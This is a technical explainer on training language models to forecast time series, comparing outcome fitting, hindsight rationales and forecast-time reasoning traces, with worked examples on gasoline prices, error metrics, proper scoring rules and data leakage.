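# Using outcomes to check reasoning traces, not to write them, when training forecasting models

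## Forecasts, outcomes and reasoning traces

Forecasting means using the information available on a given date to predict what will happen after it. Statisticians have mostly done this with models that they fit to past numbers. More recently, researchers have turned to large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, because they can take in news reports and policy announcements that numerical data leaves out. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers usually have it write out some reasoning, called a reasoning trace, before it gives its forecast.

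Past events are convenient for training a forecasting model because their outcomes are known. A developer has to choose whether the model learns to output what happened, an explanation written by someone who knew what happened, or reasoning written beforehand. These choices lead to models of quite different quality, because of what a forecast is and how good forecasts can be told from bad ones.

### The forecasting task

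*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) defines a forecasting task by its information set, which is everything available strictly before the moment of decision. The forecaster predicts a target from that set alone, and the target becomes observable only later. If the target is a number or a series of numbers, the forecaster may give a single best guess, called a point forecast. If the target is an event that will or will not happen, the forecast is a probability. What then happens is the outcome, which papers also call the ground truth or the label.

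A gasoline price makes a useful example. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation*, introduced TimesX, a benchmark that pairs 190 real-world series with text. One of its series records a daily commodity price for gasoline in dollars per gallon (well below the price at the pump), and the task is to forecast the first half of September 2024. The ingredients are these:

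- The history, x, is the past prices: $2.4116 on 2 June 2024, $2.3279 on 3 June, and so on up to the forecast date.
- The context, c, is text. It names the series and mentions that Labor Day falls on 2 September. It describes Brent crude, the international benchmark oil, as peaking at $87.43 a barrel on 4 July in a summer of generally falling prices. It also reports that on 2 June the oil exporters' group OPEC+ agreed to keep output cuts of 2.2 million barrels a day in place until September and then phase them out.
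- The future, y, is the prices from 1 to 15 September.

From x and c the model writes a trace and then a forecast, ŷ. In this example, it might write that the OPEC+ cuts still hold supply down, but that crude has drifted lower since July and the summer driving season is ending, so prices should slip by a few cents. That argument is reasonable given the information public by the end of August. The US government's Energy Information Administration (EIA) put crude oil at about 55% of the price of gasoline. The EIA also noted in *U.S. gasoline prices heading into Labor Day weekend are lower* (2024), published on 29 August, that oil and gasoline prices had generally risen for four weeks after the OPEC+ announcement and had then fallen back to roughly where they started. A forecaster could reasonably conclude that prices already reflected the June announcement.

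Information from after the forecast date must stay out of both the history and the context. Xu and colleagues describe two kinds of leakage. Feature leakage occurs when the input itself contains information from the future. TimesX prevents this by including only events announced before the first day of the forecast window. Parametric leakage occurs when the outcome was in the internet text a model was trained on, so the model can recall it. Liu and colleagues measured the effect of parametric leakage on 120 series of web-search volumes, comparing periods before and after June 2024, when the training data of two language models ended. After that date, the error of Gemini-2.0-Flash rose from 0.514 to 0.594 and that of DeepSeek-V3 from 0.606 to 0.681, on a scale where a simple seasonal forecast scores 1. The error of a purely numerical model that had not been trained on any of these series rose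 from 0.563 to 0.573, so the later months were not simply much harder to forecast.

### Base forecasts and measures of error

That numerical model was TimesFM-2.5, a time-series foundation model. Such a model is a single large network that developers train on many series of numbers, roughly as they train language models on text, and then apply to new series without further training. *A decoder-only foundation model for time-series forecasting* (2023), which introduced TimesFM, reported that a network with 200 million parameters, trained on about 100 billion time points, came close to the accuracy of models trained separately for each dataset.

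TimesFM splits a time series into patches of 32 consecutive time steps and treats each patch as a language model treats a token. The network reads the patches in order and predicts the values that come next. Training minimises the mean squared error between these predictions and the actual values, as *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting* (2026) describes. The prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the possible values, so this training pushes the model towards predicting that average.

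TimesFM-2.5, from September 2025, takes in the past values of one series and nothing else. Its successor is broader: Jain and Sen (2026), in *TimesFM-3*, describe a model with 330 million parameters that also accepts related series and known future events, such as planned sales promotions, and that ranks first among pre-trained models on three public benchmarks. But these extras enter as further series of numbers, and a news report about OPEC+ is still text. (Leakage is a worry with numerical models as well. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) cites a count by Meyer and colleagues in which only about 6% of 401 evaluation datasets had never appeared in the training data of any of 22 such models.)

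One way to use both kinds of model is to have the numerical model produce a base forecast, ỹ, from the history alone. The language model then receives x, c and ỹ and writes a trace and a revised forecast, which should often be the same as ỹ. Many papers call ỹ the prior, though it isn't a prior in the Bayesian sense. In the gasoline example, TimesFM would extend the price curve, and the language model would have to judge whether Labor Day or the OPEC+ news justifies changing that forecast.

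Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Post-Training Recipes for Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting*, use this arrangement, and they score forecasts with two ratios. Write sₜ for the seasonal naive forecast, which simply repeats the last full period of the history. Then, summing over the days t of the forecast window:

nMAE = Σ |yₜ − ŷₜ| ÷ Σ |yₜ − sₜ|

nMSE = Σ (yₜ − ŷₜ)² ÷ Σ (yₜ − sₜ)²

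Lower scores are better, and a score of 1 means the forecast did no better than repeating the past. Dividing by the naive forecast's error puts errors for gasoline prices in dollars and lithium prices in yuan on the same scale. This convention is common, and GIFT-Eval, which *t0* (2026) calls the standard benchmark for pre-trained forecasting models, also normalises by the seasonal naive forecast.

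The two ratios can differ because squaring gives large misses more weight. Suppose the naive forecast is off by 10 cents on each of three days. A forecast that is off by 5 cents every day has an nMAE of 0.5 and an nMSE of 0.25. A forecast that is right twice and off by 15 cents on the third day also has an nMAE of 0.5, but its nMSE is 0.75. Liu and colleagues compute each ratio per window and then average, so a few windows with very high ratios can dominate the result.

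Language models without special training produce such windows fairly often. The group tried eight of them first as forecasters from scratch and then as revisers of a TimesFM-2.5 forecast. Seven had a lower nMSE when revising. For Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, it fell from 11.434 to 0.878. But the unrevised TimesFM-2.5 forecast scored 0.729, and only one of the eight revisers, GPT-5, beat it, at 0.725. Starting from a base forecast therefore keeps a language model from making wild numerical errors, but most untrained revisers fail to improve on that forecast, which is the reason to train them.

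### One outcome among many possible ones

Developers had already learned to train language models on mathematics problems, where checking is simple because the question determines the answer. The answer to 17 × 24 is always 408, so a solution that ends in 398 contains a mistake.

The information available on 31 August did not determine the price of gasoline in September 2024. Liu and colleagues call an observed future a "noisy realization", meaning one draw from the many futures that the information at hand allowed. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty concerns things one could find out, such as how many sides a die has. Aleatoric uncertainty concerns what remains unknown after that, such as which side will land up. Forecasting involves both, and more reading reduces only epistemic uncertainty.

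A careful forecast can still be well off. On 5 September, inside the window of the gasoline example, OPEC+ put off its planned production increase by two months, as Oil & Gas Journal's *OPEC+ members extend voluntary production cuts for 2 months* (2024) reported. Five days later, the September edition of the EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2024) reasonably forecast higher oil prices. Brent had dropped to $73 a barrel, and the agency was aware of worries about Chinese demand. But the world was using more oil than it produced, which was shrinking inventories by an estimated 0.9 million barrels a day, and the delay would shrink them further. The agency expected Brent to rise back above $80 that month and average $82 in the last quarter. Brent averaged $74 in September and $76 in October, according to the November edition of the EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2024).

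A poorly reasoned forecast can also turn out right. Someone might have written on 31 August that gasoline would get cheaper over the next two weeks because OPEC+ was certain to start pumping more in October. That certainty was misplaced, since OPEC+ postponed the increase within days, but gasoline prices still fell. Regular gasoline averaged $3.29 a gallon on 2 September, according to the EIA's *U.S. gasoline price decreases (short version)* (2024), and $3.24 a week later, according to the EIA's *U.S. gasoline price decreases (long version)* (2024). Anyone grading only the direction of the price would mark this forecaster right and the EIA wrong.

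For probabilities there is a precise way to say what a good forecast is, even though each single outcome is partly luck. The Brier score of a forecast is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores exactly 0.25. Now let q be the true probability of the event. The expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

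= (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster controls only the term (p − q)², which reaches its minimum of zero when p = q. A forecaster therefore does best on average by stating the true probability, and a score with this property is called a proper scoring rule. Levy's question of whether a fair die will show a six is an example. A forecast of 1/6 has an expected score of 5/36, or about 0.139, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 1/2 and about 0.167 for a forecast of 0.

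The remaining term, q(1 − q), comes from chance, and no forecasting skill can remove it. Because of it, the score from one event can be badly misleading. If the die shows a six, the correct forecast of 1/6 receives a score of 0.694, while a forecast of 1.0 receives a perfect 0. Levy points out that a single training step may therefore reward a model most for answering 1.0 and punish it for the right answer. Luck averages out over many rolls, but most real questions, like the price of gasoline in one particular fortnight, come up only once.

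### Teachers, students and three things to imitate

The usual first step in teaching a language model a new task is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer collects pairs of prompts and responses and adjusts the model until it tends to produce those responses. The loss for each response token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, based on the prompt and the tokens before it. A token given a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69, and one given a probability of one in a hundred has a loss of 4.6. Training lowers the average loss. Liu and colleagues average the loss within each example, over the trace and the forecast together, so that a long trace does not count for more than a short one.

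Expert forecasters could write the responses, but Liu and colleagues judged human work too expensive and had a larger language model, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, write the traces. This is distillation, which transfers ability from the model that writes the text, called the teacher, to the model that learns from it, called the student (here Gemma-3-4B).

SFT is imitation and nothing more. The loss measures how probable the student finds the given text. It does not measure whether the text is true, or whether anyone could have written it from the prompt. Everything therefore depends on what the developer puts in the response, and for a past event there are three main candidates:

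- Direct outcome fitting trains the student to output the observed outcome itself, which in the gasoline example is the list of prices that the market went on to record.
- A hindsight rationale is a trace by a teacher that had the outcome in its prompt, and so wrote its reasoning towards a known end.
- A forecast-time trace is a trace by a teacher that had only the information available when the forecast was due: the history, the context and, where there is one, the base forecast.

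An imitation target is text that the student learns to reproduce token by token. In direct outcome fitting, the target is the outcome itself. With hindsight rationales, the target is the teacher's text, which the outcome has shaped. The developer can instead use the outcome as a verifier, only to score existing forecasts and keep or reject them. Liu and colleagues do this with forecast-time traces, keeping a trace for training only if its final forecast had a smaller mean absolute error than the base forecast. The prices of September 2024 would then affect which traces the student is trained on, without appearing in any of them. When the group trained the same student on each kind of target, only the forecast-time traces produced a model that beat the base forecast.

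## Three training targets compared on one forecasting task

Liu and colleagues compared the three training targets in May 2026, in the paper that introduced PostTime, their recipe for training a language model to revise a base forecast. Most of the paper is about the full recipe, which trains on several filtered traces per example and then adds reinforcement learning, and the comparison fills one small table. The comparison is still probably the most direct test so far of whether a forecasting teacher should have the outcome in its prompt, because the group varied the target but kept the student and task the same.

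### Data, models and training

The group used the public software behind the TimesX benchmark to build a dataset of 99 series from 2022 to 2025. Some are daily prices and exchange rates, such as gasoline, cocoa, lithium and the US dollar against the Mexican peso. Others are weekly web search volumes for subjects such as beekeeping and the cost of living. In each example, the model receives the past 96 values and forecasts the next 12, so weekly forecasts reach almost three months ahead.

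Liu and colleagues split the data at 30 January 2025 because the training data of many recent language models ends around then. Forecast windows for training end before the split and those for testing start after it, so the September 2024 gasoline window falls in the training period. The group trained on 88 of the series and kept the other 11 to test performance on unfamiliar series. They compared the training targets only on the 88 familiar series.

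TimesFM-2.5 supplied the base forecasts, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite was the teacher and Gemma-3-4B was the student. The revision prompt instructs the model to decide whether the context supports a reliable change, write its reasoning in an analysis block and end with the 12 numbers. It explicitly allows the model to leave the base forecast unchanged.

The group trained the main PostTime model for three passes through the data using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the network's original weights and trains a small set of added ones. The group ran its experiments three times and reported the averages.

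### Results

The last column below gives the difference in nMSE from the base forecast.

| Training target | nMAE | nMSE | nMSE against base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct outcome fitting | 0.881 | 1.266 | 74% higher |
| Hindsight rationales | 0.789 | 0.748 | 2.6% higher |
| Forecast-time traces | 0.781 | 0.716 | 1.8% lower |
| Base forecast (TimesFM-2.5), unrevised | 0.788 | 0.729 | – |

Direct outcome fitting did by far the worst. Its nMSE was higher than that of a forecast that repeats the last season. The student, Gemma-3-4B, also did better before training, scoring 0.877 on nMAE and 0.878 on nMSE when prompted to revise the base forecast. Direct fitting raised nMAE only to 0.881 but raised nMSE by 44%, which suggests a limited number of very large misses.

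After training on hindsight rationales, the student matched the base forecast on nMAE and did slightly worse on nMSE. The training cut the student's nMSE from 0.878 to 0.748, about four fifths of the improvement that forecast-time traces achieved. But a reviser that does slightly worse than the forecast it revises has no practical value.

The student trained on forecast-time traces beat the base forecast by 0.9% on nMAE and 1.8% on nMSE. This modest gain put a small model just ahead of GPT-5, which scored 0.783 on nMAE and 0.725 on nMSE as an untrained reviser. The full PostTime recipe reduced the errors much further, to 0.738 and 0.638.

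### The explanation from Liu and colleagues

The group argues that in mathematics and code, a student can reasonably imitate a path to the one correct answer. The context of a forecast does not determine the outcome, so "it is hard to imitate a trace with a retrospective view". At forecast time, the student lacks the information that led the teacher to its conclusion.

They also object to training on a single trace per example and recommend collecting several, because more than one line of reasoning about the future may be sound.

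This account fits the order of the rows, but the comparison does not test it directly. Liu and colleagues did not check whether the hindsight rationales contained arguments that the context could not support, which would have shown whether the retrospective view was the problem. The comparison also does not test whether using several traces per example helps, because the forecast-time student learned from only one.

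### Differences in how the traces were chosen

That single trace had also been selected using the outcome before training began. The scores of 0.781 and 0.716 are identical to those the group reports elsewhere for a training set called "Top1 effective". To make this set, the teacher wrote five traces for each example, and the group kept the one whose forecast had the smallest error, provided it beat the base forecast.

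Liu and colleagues do not report whether they filtered the hindsight rationales in the same way, how many they generated, or how they prompted the teacher for them. If they did not filter them, the two students' training traces differed both in what information the teacher had and in how strictly the researchers selected them. The table can't show how much each difference contributed to the gap.

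Applying the same filter to both kinds of trace would not have made them equal, because a teacher with the 12 future values in its prompt can copy them into its forecast and beat the base forecast every time. The filter would reject almost none of that teacher's traces. If the hindsight rationales ended in the observed values, the student was also partly learning to output the outcome itself, which is the target that did worst on its own. Some of the shortfall might then come from the numbers and not from the reasoning.

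The students may also have learned from different examples. For 1,275 of the 4,587 training examples, none of the teacher's traces beat the base forecast. The "effective" training sets seem to leave these examples out, since the version with up to three traces has the same nMSE (0.665) as a set that Liu and colleagues describe as containing only examples with at least one successful trace. The hindsight set could still have included those examples.

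Another of their results gets around part of this. The group also trained a student on three of the five forecast-time traces, picked at random. This student scored 0.767 and 0.684, so its nMSE was 6.2% lower than that of the base forecast and 8.6% lower than that of the student trained on hindsight rationales. Forecast-time traces can apparently win without help from the filter. (The accompanying prose has "raw revising" doing worse than the base forecast, which is true of most untrained revisers but not of this student.)

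However, the random set has 53.6 million tokens, compared with 12.4 million for the single best traces. If the hindsight student had only one rationale per example, it could have done worse partly because it had less text to train on. A clean test would train each student on the same examples, with one unfiltered trace per example, and vary only whether the teacher had the outcome.

### The size of the gaps

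On nMSE, direct outcome fitting is 0.537 worse than the base forecast. The two kinds of trace differ by only 0.032, and the forecast-time student is 0.013 better than the base forecast. Liu and colleagues do not report the spread across their three runs, so we cannot tell how often chance would produce a gap of 0.013 or 0.032.

A few windows could produce gaps of this size. For the unrevised base forecast, the median window had an nMSE of 0.600, but one window in a hundred was above 2.616. Lowering the nMSE of one window in a hundred by 1.3 would lower the average by 0.013. Revisers are especially prone to such extremes. In their earlier tests on TimesX, Liu and colleagues found that an untrained language model's revisions had a wider spread of errors, with worse outliers, than the TimesFM forecasts they started from.

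The test windows are not independent. Windows for weekly series are 12 weeks long but start four weeks apart, so a surprising week can count three times. The 88 series also include crude oil, gasoline and naphtha, and one shock to the oil market would affect all three. The test therefore provides less evidence than the same number of independent windows would.

Other training choices changed the results by more than the gap between the two kinds of trace. When Liu and colleagues replaced the teacher with Gemini-3-Flash, the nMSE of the fully filtered SFT model rose from 0.650 to 0.695. When they instead replaced the student with Alibaba's similarly sized Qwen3-4B, it rose to 0.739, which is worse than the base forecast, although the nMAE of 0.760 was still better. So even the best set of forecast-time traces did not reliably produce a student that beat the base forecast on squared error,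 at least before reinforcement learning. The group tested the hindsight rationales with only one teacher and one student. The resulting model was 0.019 worse than the base forecast, but a different pair could easily reverse that result.

Forecast-time traces probably work better than hindsight rationales, but this is not firmly established. The random-trace result supports it better than the original comparison does. The finding that direct outcome fitting performs poorly is much more certain.

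### What the teacher could already know

The split at January 2025 protects the test from parametric leakage, but the training examples run from 2023 to January 2025, and the training data of the teacher, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, may well cover that period. The teacher might therefore have recalled some of the prices it was supposed to forecast.

Models can't be relied on to ignore what they know when asked. Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* that models told to answer as of an earlier date still use knowledge that became available later. Stating the cutoff explicitly worked better than implying it through a historical setting. The PostTime prompt template implies the cutoff only through the dates in the history and in the requested forecast.

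In *Forecasting With LLMs*, Merchant and Levy (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into features that people can interpret, to look for the same problem inside the models. Amplifying features linked to awareness of time substantially reduced the use of later knowledge, but adjusting the features that seemed linked to that use had no effect.

If the teacher did recall outcomes, the filter would tend to select the affected traces, because their forecasts would be unusually accurate. The forecast-time traces would then contain some hindsight too, and the contrast between the two students would be less sharp than it looks.

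Recall does not appear to have been a large factor. The group found that at least one of the teacher's five traces beat the base forecast in 72% of examples from the training period and 71% from the test period, when the teacher should have had nothing to recall. Widespread recall would probably have produced a bigger difference. The check is coarse, though, because it counts a narrow win the same as a near-perfect forecast.

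Hindsight could also enter through the context. According to Liu and colleagues, the TimesX software finds peaks in a series and then searches the web for events that might explain them. Even an event announced before the forecast window might be in the data only because the software searched for the cause of a peak inside the window. Dating errors are a smaller worry, because in a manual check of 50 cases, 94% of the dates were exact, 4% were too late and only 2% were too early. None of this obviously favours one kind of trace over the other, but it could make every student look better than it should in comparison with TimesFM, which receives no text.

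### Replication and later work

Liu and colleagues promised to release their dataset, code and models once a venue accepted the paper. By early December 2026, no such release, revised version of the paper or independent replication seems to have appeared. They presented the underlying benchmark, TimesX, at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026. The benchmark's software for building datasets is public, so another group could assemble similar training examples.

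The original traces would still be useful, partly because the reported counts do not match. Five traces for each of 4,587 examples would be 22,935, but the PostTime appendix gives a pool of 38,160 candidates.

A later system, *JudgeCast* (Kwon, Jeong and Lee, 2026), made good use of hindsight without changing its language model's weights. It gave the model a memory of past cases to consult. Once an outcome is known, the model receives the error of the base forecast and writes four alternative judgements of how factors such as rain or a sales promotion should have changed that forecast. The model then turns each of these judgements, and its original one, into a numerical adjustment without the error in its prompt. The system stores the best result only if it beats the unadjusted base forecast.

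Memories built this way improved later forecasts more reliably than memories of the model's original decisions. Kwon and colleagues caution that a judgement can pass this test without being right about what each factor did. Their result concerns examples that a model consults, not text that it learns to imitate, so it does not contradict the PostTime comparison. It suggests that explanations written after the outcome can be useful if they first have to pass a forecasting test.

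Some developers still train on hindsight rationales. *TimeOmni-o1* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, November 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write traces for 5,067 forecasting examples. The prompt included the future values but instructed Claude not to cite any specific one. The system passes the language model's internal representation of the trace to a numerical model, which makes the forecast. It outperformed both of its component models used alone. Because the numerical model also trains directly on forecast error, a flawed trace may do less damage there than in PostTime, where the student writes the forecast itself.

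## Training a language model to output the observed outcome

Direct outcome fitting trains the student on observed outcomes, yet it had an nMSE of 1.266 in the PostTime comparison. Numerical models such as TimesFM also train on observed outcomes, but they forecast well. Much of the difference comes from how a language model learns a number.

### Numbers as strings of tokens

Liu and colleagues do not give the exact format the directly fitted student had to use for the recorded values, but in their other prompts they ask for one line per date, containing the date and its value.

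Suppose that gasoline cost $1.95 on one of those dates. Gemma 3 represents each digit as a separate token, according to *AI-rithmetic* (2026), so the student has to produce "1", ".", "9" and "5" in turn. Song and Bahri (2025), in *Decoding-based Regression*, write the probability of the whole number as a product:

p(1.95) = p(1) × p(. after 1) × p(9 after 1.) × p(5 after 1.9)

The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of this product, which equals the sum of the losses on the individual tokens. If the student gives the four tokens probabilities of 0.99, 0.99, 0.5 and 0.1, their losses are 0.01, 0.01, 0.69 and 2.30. During training, the student predicts each digit from the correct earlier digits, but when it forecasts, it continues from the digits it has already written, so a wrong first digit stays in the number.

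The loss on a token depends only on the probability the student gives to the correct token. If the student gives the final 5 a probability of 0.1, the loss is 2.30 whether it puts the remaining 0.9 on 4, which is one cent off, or on 0, which is five cents off. *Beyond Token-level Supervision* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a target of 100, where 101 and 200 are each wrong by one token.

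A flexible enough model that minimises cross-entropy over the whole population learns the true distribution of outcomes, because cross-entropy is a strictly proper score (Lukasik, Meng and colleagues, 2025, *Better Autoregressive Regression with LLMs via Regression-Aware Fine-Tuning*). But the student has only a finite set of examples from which to learn which numbers are close to each other, and it may not learn this fully. Song and Bahri warn that a trained model can keep a tiny probability of writing an arbitrarily large number, even if the true values are bounded. A few such numbers can make the average squared error very large.

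### The cost of sampling from the right distribution

Even a student that learned the distribution perfectly could have a high squared error. The following calculation illustrates this, but Liu and colleagues do not offer it as their explanation.

Let Y be the outcome, and let μ and σ² be its mean and variance given what is known at forecast time. A forecaster who always states the mean has an expected squared error of

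E(Y − μ)² = σ².

A language model usually produces text by sampling, which means drawing each token at random according to its probability. A perfect student would therefore write a number Ŷ drawn from the same distribution as Y. Given the information available, the two draws are independent, so the cross term in the expansion is zero:

E(Y − Ŷ)² = E(Y − μ)² + E(Ŷ − μ)² = 2σ².

Suppose that gasoline is equally likely to cost $1.90 or $2.10. A forecast of $2.00 is always 10 cents off, so its squared error is 100 square cents. A model trained perfectly to output the observed outcome writes 1.90 half the time and 2.10 half the time. It is exactly right half the time and 20 cents off the other half, so its average squared error is 200 square cents. Its average absolute error is 10 cents, the same as for the $2.00 forecast.

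*The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (2017) proves the same result for image restoration. Drawing a restored picture at random from the possible originals gives exactly twice the lowest achievable squared error. The larger error can be acceptable for pictures, because the average of many possible originals, which has the lowest error, is blurry. A sampled series of prices also looks realistic, but its jumps tend to fall on the wrong days.

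Always choosing the most probable answer removes the randomness of sampling, but its expected squared error can be even larger. In *Regression-aware Inference with LLMs*, Lukasik, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that predicts the star rating of a product review and assigns a probability of 0.3 to one star, 0.3 to three stars and 0.4 to five stars. If those probabilities are right, answering "five" has an expected squared error of 6.0. Sampling an answer from the probabilities reduces this to 5.52, and answering with their mean, 3.2 stars, reduces it to 2.76.

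A better remedy is to draw several answers and average them. With K independent draws, the expected squared error falls to σ²(1 + 1/K), which for 16 draws is only 6% above the minimum. Lukasik, Narasimhan and colleagues tried this on a task where the model rates how similar two sentences are. With a small PaLM-2 model, the average of 16 answers had a root mean squared error of 0.649. Choosing the most probable token at each step gave 0.685, and picking the most probable of the 16 answers gave 1.019.

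Liu and colleagues do not report how they drew forecasts from the directly fitted student, so sampling may have contributed to its error, but it probably does not explain all of it. If outcomes follow a bell curve, sampling raises squared error by 100% and absolute error by 41%. The student's nMSE was 74% higher than that of the base forecast, but its nMAE was only 12% higher. The increase in nMSE is larger, relative to the increase in nMAE, than sampling from a bell curve would produce. It fits better with occasional extreme numbers of the kind Song and Bahri describe.

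### Noise and context

The student model was also far from a perfect learner. The PostTime training period supplied 4,587 examples with 12 future values each, or about 55,000 numbers. Each prompt came with a single outcome, which was partly due to chance. For example, gasoline prices after 5 September 2024 reflect OPEC+'s decision that day to postpone its production increase, which a prompt from 31 August could not include. Training still makes the model more likely to output those prices after that prompt. Over enough similar cases, such surprises would cancel out, but with a few thousand examples, a large network can instead link them to incidental details of the prompt.

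Song and Bahri analyse a simpler version of this problem, in which all N training values come from one distribution and the model writes them with k binary digits. Each extra digit makes the learned distribution finer but doubles an error term, 2ᵏ/N, because fewer values fall into each bin. With 16,384 simulated draws from a bell curve, the error was lowest at about five binary digits, which distinguish only 32 values. With fewer draws and many digits, their network had less error than the formula predicts, probably because it tends to learn smooth distributions. A forecasting student has a harder task, since it is trained on one draw from each of thousands of different distributions.

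The response also contains no words, so it does not show the student how to weigh the context. A good forecaster would ask whether gasoline prices already reflected the June announcement by OPEC+, and a list of prices does not demonstrate that step. The student could in principle learn to connect news with prices internally, but its only evidence is a small shift in the digits, mixed with noise.

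Noise seems to matter more here than the number of examples. In *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*, Park, Chae and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on bare numbers, with about 6,000 examples per task. The model read a program's source code and predicted its memory use or running time without writing any reasoning. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.93 with actual memory use and 0.61 with running time, compared with 0.27 and 0.23 for the same model with examples in its prompt and no fine-tuning. A program's code largely determines how much memory it needs, so the target contains little random variation that the model could learn by mistake. Park and colleagues also averaged 32 samples for each prediction, which removes nearly all of the sampling penalty.

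### How numerical models fit outcomes

Numerical foundation models use a different loss. Suppose two training examples have the same history, but the price afterwards was $1.90 in one and $2.10 in the other. A model that minimises squared error learns to forecast $2.00, which neither example contains. A language model trained with cross-entropy learns to write each price half the time. If it has not fully learned which second digit goes with which first digit, it will sometimes write $1.10 or $2.90.

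Other numerical models learn quantiles, which are values that the outcome stays below with a given probability. For a probability level τ, a forecast f and an outcome y, the quantile loss is

τ(y − f) if y is at least f, and (1 − τ)(f − y) if y is lower.

At τ = 0.9, the loss is 9 for a forecast that is 10 cents too low and 1 for a forecast that is 10 cents too high. The best forecast is therefore the value that the outcome exceeds 10% of the time. At τ = 0.5, the two losses are equal, so the best forecast is the median.

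In *STRIDE*, Ahamed, Parmar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the numerical model Chronos-2 on outcomes alone as a control for their system, which trains its numerical models with this loss. Fine-tuning lowered the error on all five datasets, though usually only slightly. Measured relative to a naive forecast, the error fell from 1.012 to 0.996 on weekly solar power and from 0.647 to 0.523 on a series from cloud computing. PromptCast, which writes its forecasts as text, had a higher error on all five datasets than Chronos-2 had before fine-tuning, including 3.370 on solar power.

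Numerical models also have far more data to average over. The original TimesFM trained on about 100 billion time points, nearly two million times the number of future values in the PostTime training set.

Language models can close some of this gap. Su and Lease (2026) note in *RELISH* that models that write numbers as text have matched or beaten models that output a number directly, but that this took large-scale training on massive proprietary datasets. Changing the loss takes fewer resources. Lukasik, Meng and colleagues average the possible numbers, weighted by the probabilities the language model gives them, and train the model to minimise the squared error of that average. In their tests on tasks such as rating text, this consistently beat standard fine-tuning. An observed outcome can therefore be a good training target if the loss trains the model to predict an average rather than to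 reproduce the digits of a single outcome.

### Yes-or-no events

For an event that will or will not happen, cross-entropy already does this. The target is a single token, "yes" or "no". If the true probability of the event is q and the student gives "yes" a probability of p, the expected loss is

−q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p).

Its slope with respect to p is zero only at p = q, so the student does best by giving "yes" its true probability, q. Like the Brier score, this is a proper scoring rule.

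The developer has to read that probability from the model instead of sampling an answer. For an event with a probability of 30%, a forecast of 0.3 has an expected Brier score of 0.21. A model that answers "yes" 30% of the time, with each answer treated as a forecast of 1 or 0, has an expected score of 0.42, again twice as high.

Soru and Marshall (2025), in *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events*, used GPT-4o's token probabilities in a related way. They averaged all the model's candidate percentages, weighting each by its probability. On 72 test events, their system had a Brier score of 0.186, compared with 0.236 for GPT-4o alone. They did not fine-tune the model, but their system also searched for news and applied a correction fitted to the outcomes of other events in the same dataset, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the averaging alone.

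Fine-tuning on "yes" and "no" can thus teach a model to state good probabilities, but it does not teach the model to write better reasoning traces. The loss covers only one token, so the model never practises writing out reasons why the event might or might not happen.

### Forecasting from scratch and revising

A directly fitted student may also have to do the numerical work that a base forecast would otherwise do. The test of eight untrained language models, with and without a TimesFM-2.5 forecast in the prompt, gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Liu and colleagues also averaged the language model's own forecast with the TimesFM one. The table shows each method's nMSE on the 88 familiar series, where TimesFM alone scored 0.729.

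| Model | From scratch | Revising the base forecast | Averaged with the base forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.299 | 0.725 | 0.791 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 8.890 | 9.375 | 2.715 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 3.101 | 2.966 | 1.234 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 10.014 | 7.349 | 2.992 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 13.445 | 6.716 | 3.905 |
| Qwen-3-VL-32B | 1.122 | 1.026 | 0.753 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.762 | 0.787 | 1.154 |
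| Gemma-3-4B | 11.434 | 0.878 | – |

Revising raised the nMSE of only one model, Gemini-3.1-Pro, and lowered the nMAE of six of the eight models. The models returned enough values to fill the forecast window 96% of the time when revising, but only 77% of the time when forecasting from scratch. On the 11 series that the group kept separate, revising lowered the nMSE of six models and raised that of Qwen-3-VL-32B and GPT-OSS-120B.

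Averaging involves no judgement, yet it had a lower nMSE than revising for five of the seven models tested both ways, so these gains do not show that the models were good at judging when to change a forecast. Moving a wildly wrong forecast halfway towards a sensible one cuts its squared error to roughly a quarter, and much of the benefit of a base forecast may come from this kind of anchoring.

Liu and colleagues do not say whether the directly fitted student had the base forecast in its prompt. If the student forecast from scratch, training cut its nMSE from 11.434 to 1.266, a large improvement that still left it well behind TimesFM. If it had the base forecast, training made it worse, raising its nMSE from 0.878 to 1.266. In that case, the training data would also have given it no chance to learn when to leave a forecast unchanged. Recorded prices almost never match a base forecast exactly,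 so practically every example would have shown a changed forecast. That includes the 1,275 examples in which none of the teacher's five attempts improved on TimesFM, where keeping the base forecast was probably the best choice.

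## How a rationale written after the outcome differs from a forecast

Hindsight rationales supply the reasoning that a bare list of recorded prices lacks. Developers first used them for question answering, where they worked.

### The hint in STaR

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) wanted to teach a model to reason step by step without paying people to write out the steps. They gave GPT-J, an open 6-billion-parameter model, a few worked examples and had it write a rationale and an answer for every question in a training set. They kept the rationales that ended in the correct answer, fine-tuned the original model on them, and repeated the process with the improved model.

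This loop eventually stalls, because a question that the model always gets wrong never produces a training example. For these questions, the group put the correct answer in the prompt. In one example, the question was where you put your grapes just before checking out, and the option "grocery cart" was marked as correct. The model then only had to write a rationale leading to that answer, which the group called rationalisation. They removed the marked answer from the prompt before training, so the model learned to produce the rationale from the question alone.

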